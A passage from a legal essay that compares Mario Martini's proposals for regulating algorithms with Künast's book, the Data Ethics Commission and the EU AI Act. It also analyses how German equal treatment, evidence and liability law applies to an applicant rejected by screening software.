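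In the 2019 opinion, Martini drafted a provision under which providers would publish their declaration every year and keep it permanently available on their website. The authority could fine them if the declaration was demonstrably wrong. He had become more sceptical about codes in general, citing research that cast doubt on whether they significantly influence programmers' ethical decisions. Many were too vague, had no sanctions or largely repeated existing law. He still considered the section 161 model sound.

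### Künast's version

In *Algorithmen* (2018), Renate Künast, a Green member of the Bundestag and former consumer protection minister, called the essay the best legal account of the area in need of regulation. She adopted most of Martini's proposals, including labels, the package leaflet, inspection before use, risk management and a wider right for associations to sue. Her chapter cites the essay, so in this case the influence is documented.

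Künast went further than Martini on inspection. She wanted the inspecting body to be independent and to receive no funding from companies. Software that public authorities use in central institutions of justice, health care, education and social assistance would need its approval, which would have to ensure that they use no black-box algorithms there. Martini wanted the state to inspect such systems, but Künast's condition would exclude some of them. Taken literally, it would rule out many neural networks even if they made fewer mistakes than the officials they assist.

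Künast and Martini differ less on trade secrets than it first appears. Martini proposes in camera procedures that examine a system's learning mechanisms while preserving the company's secrets, and Künast accepts them. She also considers it inadmissible to invoke trade secrets where fundamental rights are affected. This is compatible with such procedures if she means that secrecy may limit who sees the material but must never prevent an examination.

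Künast also suggests that a new state institution might prepare and publish the forecasts of risks to fundamental rights, which Martini leaves to the operators. Companies would then not assess themselves, but the institution would need access to a great many systems. She accepts self-regulation only as a supplement to law and independent checks, and compares it with corporate social responsibility, which she regards as non-binding and impossible to control. She does not mention the code modelled on section 161.

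### What Martini changed in 2019

The 2019 book, *Blackbox Algorithmus*, keeps the order of measures before, during and after use. It adds a comparison with other risky technologies, and Martini draws on this comparison in the opinion. German law sorts medicines into those that anyone may sell, those that only pharmacies may sell and those that require a prescription. Medicines generally need approval before sale, but homeopathic ones only need registration. In financial trading, high-frequency trading firms need a permit, and firms must label algorithmic orders and document how their systems work.

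The law can grade duties by risk, as it does for medicines, but medicines are an imperfect model for algorithms. They are classified by active substance, while the same software can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, so Martini wants more criteria for classifying algorithms. A medicine also stays the same after approval, while an algorithm can change. Algorithmic trading is a closer model in this respect, because the authorities can demand information about systems already in operation.

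Martini had also become more cautious about prior inspection. In the opinion he writes that market approval imposes considerable bureaucracy and usually goes too far. He thinks it may be appropriate when public authorities use software to examine and allocate benefits such as university places or subsidies, when an application threatens serious harm to fundamental rights, especially health, or when it could significantly affect elections or public debate. This is a narrower requirement for public bodies than in the essay, where almost all their software would have needed inspection.

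Martini emphasizes rules about content instead of general approval. Anyone who uses profiling for sensitive decisions should have to prove a statistically valid connection between the input data and the predicted result. They could use only criteria that are demonstrably relevant and legally permissible, and the requirements would rise with the potential harm. The legal condition matters because an accurate correlation can still disadvantage a protected group. A good model's results should also come with an estimate of their uncertainty.

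The opinion also proposes stronger supervision during use. Operators above a certain size and level of sensitivity would name a person responsible for risk management, with a role like an insurance company's actuary. A public register would collect the risk assessments. Authorities would have permanent access to the system actually in use through a technical interface, so that a company could not show them one version and run another.

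Martini's example for the interface is credit scoring. The OpenSCHUFA project had asked people to donate their data so that outsiders could examine SCHUFA's score, but it was soon limited by the small amount and variety of data it had. He would still not give associations direct access, since tests could expose trade secrets or disrupt the system. Instead, authorised associations could compel the authority to run a test if they presented evidence of a violation.

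Martini rejects a single authority for algorithms because supervision requires knowledge of competition, data protection and discrimination law, the German states enforce most federal laws, and EU law guarantees independent data protection authorities. He instead proposes a federal support unit whose technical experts would help the existing authorities, as the Federal Office for Information Security does in its field. The state could also entrust inspections to a private body, as it does with the TÜV for vehicles, but that body would need strict legal safeguards because it would learn companies' secrets.

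The most important correction is to the threshold for regulation. The essay had relied on company size, but in the opinion Martini explains why this is a poor measure. The number of employees does not indicate how sensitive the data are, and a company can threaten privacy without billions in revenue, as Cambridge Analytica did in the Facebook data scandal. Turnover might at most justify relief for small companies. The number of people affected is not reliable either, because millions use a calculator app without danger, while 80 robots that transport chemicals can do great harm.

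Martini defines risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, but wants legislators to make a qualitative judgement too. A state body would first rate typical applications as having high, considerable or low sensitivity for fundamental rights. An operator could then obtain a lower rating by taking precautions, such as anonymising the data. Highly sensitive systems might need certification or an external audit, as well as the interface for the authority and a function that gives reasons. His list of areas for stricter rules includes credit scoring and the selection of job applicants. The essay did not define "personality-sensitive", and this scheme fills much of that gap, though the overall judgement still leaves companies with some uncertainty.

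Martini also concluded that the GDPR prevents Germany from introducing, on its own, a general inspection of software that processes personal data. Germany could still require approval for medical software, care robots or automated driving, because such rules protect interests other than data protection. Legislators could not let an expert commission decide which software falls under the rules, because the German constitution allows private experts to advise on binding rules but not to make them.

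### The Data Ethics Commission

The federal Data Ethics Commission, whose 16 members included Martini, presented its report in October 2019. It recommended an EU regulation on algorithmic systems and sorted them into five levels by their potential for harm. Systems on the lowest level would need no special rules. Those on the second would be subject to duties such as transparency and a published risk assessment. Those on the third could also need approval before use, and those on the fourth a live interface for the authorities. The commission recommended a complete or partial ban on systems on the fifth level, whose potential for harm it considered unacceptable.

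The commission also favoured a national centre of competence to support existing authorities, and a code that operators would either follow or explain why they had not. All of this resembles the opinion, which Martini had completed in May. He was a member of the commission, so it is plausible that he had some influence, but the resemblance does not show which member proposed what.

Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who co-chaired the commission, said at a Science Media Center press briefing that she had been closely involved in parts of the AI Act's early development. Her involvement also links the commission to the Act, but it is not evidence that Martini's essay shaped the Act.

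### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Besides credit scoring, its list of high-risk uses covers recruitment, education, public benefits and law enforcement. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. The Act does not use company size to decide what is high-risk, which follows the same principle as the opinion and departs from the essay's last limit. Small companies may, however, supply simpler technical documentation.

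| Martini's proposal | AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| State inspection before use | Article 43: conformity assessment | For most listed uses, the provider assesses itself |
| Standards for training and data | Article 10: data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | The Act also requires a check for possible bias |
| Risk management during use | Article 9: risk management over the whole life of the system | The duty falls on the provider, while Martini addressed mainly the operator |
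| Logging of processes, parameters and learning steps | Articles 12, 19 and 26: automatic logs, kept for at least six months | The Act requires a record of relevant events, not of every parameter |
| Published risk assessment | Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Only some operators must carry it out, and they report to the authority |
| Public register | Articles 49 and 71: EU database | It lists systems and contains only summaries of some assessments |
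| Code with a duty to comply or explain | Article 95: voluntary codes of conduct | No duty to explain departures |

The Act differs most from Martini's proposals on prior inspection. Before selling a program that selects job applicants or calculates credit scores, the provider must check for itself whether the program meets the Act's requirements. The same applies to most software for public authorities, for which Martini had wanted inspection as a rule. An outside body may have to assess some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already need an external assessment. In Germany, TÜV companies are among the bodies that assess medical devices, so that field has something close to a literal "Algorithmen-TÜV".

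The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This spares the provider constant reassessment, but it relies on the provider to foresee how the system will develop. During use, the provider must monitor the system's performance. Authorities can obtain the training data and, as a last resort, the source code, but they do not have the permanent interface that Martini proposed.

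The AI Act's impact assessment is also narrower than Martini's. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry it out before first use. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to. Public authorities must enter a summary in the EU database, but a bank does not have to publish its assessment, so an applicant still cannot compare the risks at two banks in the way Martini imagined.

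The duties take effect in stages. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Providers who follow harmonised standards are presumed to meet the Act's requirements, so private standards bodies have considerable influence on what the Act requires in practice, a problem Martini had raised for German law.

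A ministry draft of autumn 2025 named the Federal Network Agency as the central authority for supervising AI in Germany. At the Science Media Center briefing, Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), welcomed the plan to keep specialised authorities for fields such as medical devices and finance and add a central body that pools expertise. This arrangement is close to the support unit Martini proposed. But Hacker thought the draft might breach EU law, because it made a new chamber at the agency responsible for sensitive areas such as law enforcement and biometrics, which the Act assigns to data protection authorities. He also saw a constitutional problem in having a federal agency supervise AI in schools, since the states are responsible for education.

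Recruiting staff may prove as difficult as jurisdiction. Patrick Glauner, a professor of artificial intelligence in Deggendorf, said at the same briefing that the public service often hires IT experts on temporary contracts and at the pay grade of a grammar school teacher. Martini had considered a private testing company partly because it might recruit such people more easily.

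## A rejected job applicant: equal treatment law, proof and liability

Martini writes that people called Mandy, Kevin or Mohammed fail automated screening more often because algorithms typically associate these names with low reliability. His footnote cites a discussion of online personality tests, which is at best indirect evidence about names. The example is still useful because German law treats the three names differently.

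Suppose a company's software rejects an applicant called Mohammed before anyone has read his documents. The General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) already applies, because it covers access to employment and protects applicants as well as employees. It prohibits disadvantaging people because of race, ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual identity. The name Mohammed points to ethnic origin or religion, even though the Act does not list first names. It is enough that the protected characteristic contributed to the rejection, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

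Kevin and Mandy are worse off, because they have no claim unless their names count against them as a sign of sex or age. The prejudice against Kevin mainly concerns social class, and Mandy is a name many Germans associate with the former East. In 2010 the Stuttgart labour court dismissed the claim of a woman whose application had come back marked "Ossi", slang for an East German, with a minus sign. The court held that East Germans are not an ethnic group. In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes (AGG)* (2026), the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte calls for adding social status to the AGG's list of protected characteristics, which would help Kevin. Martini wants to extend the areas the AGG covers, but not the list of characteristics.

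Software can also disadvantage a group without using the characteristic itself. In the 2019 opinion, Martini describes a program that learns to rate employees as excellent by the hours they work, which disadvantages women because they work part-time far more often. The AGG covers such indirect discrimination too, but the employer has a defence if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The dispute is then about whether working hours show who does the job well. The obstacles to a claim are therefore mostly practical, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte goes too far when it writes that the AGG currently offers no way to act against discrimination by such systems.

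### The proposed number 9

Outside employment, the AGG applies to most private contracts only if they are insurance contracts or mass transactions, in which it hardly matters who the customer is. To fill this gap, Martini suggests adding a number 9 to section 2(1), which lists the areas the act covers. It would cover unequal treatment between private parties that results from an algorithmic evaluation of data or an automated decision. This would add nothing for Mohammed, as a job applicant, but it could help a loan applicant, because lawyers disagree on whether a loan that depends on the customer's creditworthiness is a mass transaction.

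The amendment would not work by itself, because section 2 only lists areas. The prohibition for private contracts is in section 19, whose wider ban on ethnic discrimination refers to numbers 5 to 8 of that list. In the 2019 opinion, Martini mentions amending section 19(1) as an alternative, which would be more direct. Under either version, someone who turns down a contract partner out of personal prejudice might remain free to do so, while someone who relies on a program for the same refusal would not. The best reason for treating them differently is scale, since one program can repeat the same error in thousands of cases.

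By 2019 Martini had become more cautious. He points to the AGG's history of abusive claims by "AGG hoppers", people who apply for jobs just to be rejected and demand compensation. As an alternative to the general extension, he suggests adding a few sensitive areas, such as consumer contracts based on scoring, or single risky techniques, such as facial recognition. This narrower version is easier to defend because it covers decisions that can change someone's life plans and excludes trivial ones.

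### The finding behind the decision

*Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* (Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann 2019) raises the more basic objection that equal treatment law intervenes too late. The paper does not mention Martini's essay, in which he thanks Wiebke Fröhlich as a former member of his staff. Its example is a program of the Austrian employment service that sorts jobseekers into three groups by their prospects, so that the service can concentrate its support on the middle group. The program marked women down for being women, and marked down women but not men for having children to care for. The head of the service replied that the program merely depicted the disadvantages women really face.

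A ban on discrimination applies only if someone has been treated less favourably. A court can therefore review the decision on support, but not the rating behind it. Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann consider the rating itself the problem. A case worker who reads that women have poor prospects will expect this of every woman. Each woman must then show that she differs from the statistic, without knowing how the program produced it. They argue that the rating already interferes with informational self-determination, because strangers build a picture of a person from other people's data. They think the law could prohibit certain statistical evaluations altogether in especially sensitive areas, including those that use stand-ins for sex, such as part-time work.

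The objection is strong where one rating influences many later decisions. It matters less for Mohammed, whose rejection is itself a decision that a court can review. It also exposes a limit of Martini's number 9, which would cover only private parties and so would not apply to a public employment service. German law has since moved a little in the direction Fröhlich and Spiecker genannt Döhmann proposed. Section 37a BDSG bans the use of names and addresses, among other data, in scores behind automated decisions, but the ban does not apply directly where a personnel manager actually makes the decision.

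Spiecker genannt Döhmann returned to the subject with Emanuel Towfigh in *Automatisch benachteiligt* (2023), a legal opinion for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. They examine the AGG specifically and conclude that, in its current form, it can meet the challenge only to a limited extent. The agency had asked them to consider not only the employer but also the producers of the software and the companies that own the data.

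The current reform of the AGG does not take up this work. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte found nothing on algorithms in the draft that the ministries circulated in April 2026. The government's bill followed on 1 June and had its first reading in the Bundestag that month. The legal affairs committee held a hearing on 5 October. Von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, argues that the bill only partly achieves its aims of better protection, stronger enforcement and clearer law. It was still pending when she wrote on 30 October, although the deadline for implementing the EU directives it is supposed to implement was 19 June.

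### What the applicant has to prove

Mohammed has received a standard rejection letter. He may not know that software was involved, let alone what it did with his name. Martini compares people in this position with patients and buyers of defective products, who also cannot see what happened inside the hospital or factory. He cites a 1968 judgment in which the Federal Court of Justice required a vaccine manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault after a farmer's vaccinated chickens died of fowl pest. In medical law, courts presume that a doctor's gross error caused the patient's harm.

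Martini proposes a graduated burden of proof for software. The claimant only has to present facts that make it more likely than not that the decision used an unlawful criterion. The provider must then rebut this by producing logs of what the program did, proving that it supervised the system adequately, or casting doubt on the causal link in some other way. If this means revealing parts of the code, the court can examine them in camera. A provider that refuses to disclose enough is liable.

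Section 22 AGG already works in a similar way, as Martini notes in a footnote. If the applicant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Martini's proposal therefore matters mainly for claims outside the AGG. It is also weaker than section 22 in one respect, because under the AGG an employer cannot defend itself by showing that it supervised the software carefully if the applicant's name still counted against them. Martini's version suits ordinary negligence claims, in which a defendant who took enough care is not liable, but applicants would lose protection if it replaced section 22.

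The harder part is finding the first facts that suggest discrimination. In the Meister case (2012), a woman of Russian origin was twice rejected for a job as a software developer. The CJEU held that the equal treatment directives give a rejected applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or why. A court may count the employer's silence against it, but the Federal Labour Court did not do so in her case, and she lost. The GDPR's right to an explanation now helps if the software alone made the decision. Otherwise the applicant needs evidence from other sources.

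The 2019 opinion mentions tests as such evidence. Suppose an association sends 50 employers who use the same software two equivalent applications each, one from a Lukas and one from a Mohammed. In 33 cases both get the same answer, in 14 only Lukas is invited, and in 3 only Mohammed is. If the name made no difference, each of the 17 unequal results would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. If the association has direct access to the software, a single pair of applications that differ only in the name is enough, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. Testing software in this way is easier than proving what a personnel manager was thinking.

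Such a test takes time and money that a single applicant rarely has, and the deadlines are short. Mohammed must claim compensation in writing within two months of the rejection, though the courts do not let the period start before he knows of the discrimination. He then has three months to sue. The government wants to extend the first period to four months, while the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte wants three years, or at least twelve months. Stein (2026) objects in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage* that adjustments like the government's miss the core of the problem.

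A longer period would also have to fit the rules on keeping logs. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, employers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under the present deadlines, a rejected applicant normally has to sue within five months of the rejection. With the proposed four-month period, the applicant could sue as late as seven months after the rejection, when the employer may already have deleted the logs.

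### Who pays

If Mohammed wins, the employer must compensate him for the discrimination itself, even if it was not at fault. This compensation is capped at three months' salary if he would not have got the job even without discrimination. Under the AGG, he can recover lost earnings only if the employer was at fault, and he can't demand the job. Buying the program from another company is unlikely to protect the employer, since the Federal Labour Court held in 2004 that an employer was responsible for a discriminatory job advertisement even though the public employment service had placed it. The AGG gives Mohammed no claim against the software company, even though its program may have caused the same rejection at many other employers.

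Martini considers strict liability, meaning liability without fault, only for more dangerous uses. He thinks that software, unlike a car, does not generally create a danger merely by operating. But for medical applications or care robots, where life and health are at stake, he can imagine strict liability modelled on the rules for animals, road traffic and medicines. Whoever profits from the software would be liable for its errors, even if a learning system behaved unforeseeably. Insurance would be compulsory, so that the victim is not left suing a company that cannot pay. The passage on strict liability in the 2019 opinion keeps the restriction to especially sensitive uses but does not mention insurance.

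In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for the same combination of strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission did not adopt this proposal, and the EU instead extended product liability to software in Directive 2024/2853. A manufacturer is liable without fault if its product is defective, and courts must take into account that a product may continue to learn after its sale. The rules on evidence resemble Martini's graduated burden. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence while protecting trade secrets, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The directive requires no insurance, and the victim still has to establish a defect, though such presumptions can help, whereas the keeper of a car is liable if the car caused the harm while in operation.

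This considerably helps someone injured by a care robot but does not help Mohammed, because the directive covers death, injury to body or mental health, damage to property, and the loss of private data. According to its preamble, discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive, which applies to products placed on the market after that date. The German government's bill for a new Product Liability Act, presented in December 2025, follows the directive's list of damage.

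Another EU proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, would have come closer to helping him. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as its example. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants can still rely on section 22 AGG against the employer, but the directive would also have made it easier to sue a negligent software company.

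### Who else may sue

Martini doubts that individuals will enforce the law by themselves. Someone who suffers a limited harm rationally avoids a long lawsuit with an uncertain outcome, even if society would benefit from it. Martini therefore wants competitors to be able to issue formal warnings, the usual first step in German unfair competition law, over discriminatory software and to sue if necessary. Companies have an economic interest in stopping their rivals' unlawful practices and often understand the technology.

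This works better for shops and lenders than for recruitment. A company whose software turns away good applicants mainly harms itself, and its rivals can hire those applicants. In the 2019 opinion, Martini also worries that lawyers would send warnings just to collect the fees, so he suggests limiting the costs to fixed amounts. The legislature chose a different solution for data protection in 2020. Competitors can still warn a company with fewer than 250 employees, but they can't recover the cost.

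Until the Federal Court of Justice ruled on 27 March 2025, it was disputed whether competitors could take action over data protection breaches at all. In two cases about pharmacists who sold medicines through Amazon, the court allowed a competitor to sue over the processing of customers' health data without explicit consent. On the same day it confirmed that consumer associations can sue over missing information about data processing. That case concerned Facebook's App Centre as it looked in 2012, which supports Martini's point that judgments on software can come too late. None of these rulings lets a competitor or an association sue an employer for discrimination under the AGG.

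Martini wanted to extend consumer associations' existing right to sue to all personality-sensitive software, so that they could act without waiting for an individual case. In 2019 he added that only vetted, registered non-profit associations should have this right. Since October 2023, such associations have also been able to claim money or other redress for consumers if at least 50 may be affected. The higher regional courts hear these actions, while the labour courts hear disputes about job applications.

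Under the AGG, anti-discrimination associations can advise Mohammed and support him in court, but they cannot sue in their own name. A works council or trade union can take an employer to court over gross violations, but it cannot claim compensation for Mohammed. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte wants associations to be able to bring a victim's claim and to sue without an individual victim. It argues that discrimination often becomes visible only in statistics, which applies particularly to software. A motion published by the Deutscher Bundestag in June 2026 also calls for associations to have the right to sue. The ministries' April draft did not include such a right.

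The draft did include an arbitration body at the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. Martini had proposed a state-funded body with special expertise in algorithms, to make seeking redress cheaper and easier for people who would never go to court. The planned body would deal with all kinds of discrimination, so its value in Mohammed's case would depend on whether it could examine the software.

Even a successful lawsuit may leave the software in use. A civil judgment normally binds only the two parties, so the employer can pay Mohammed and reject the next applicant with the same name. Martini suggests that courts could order the provider to stop using a program they have found discriminatory, with effect for everyone. Alternatively, consumer associations could join a lawsuit under the AGG and apply for such an order. He sees a difficulty in that German civil courts generally decide on the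 facts the parties present, so a provider that fails to dispute a claim can lose even if the claim is untrue. That is acceptable between two parties but a weak basis for a ban that affects everyone. Letting an association join would reduce the problem, because it could supply the technical evidence that the applicant lacks.
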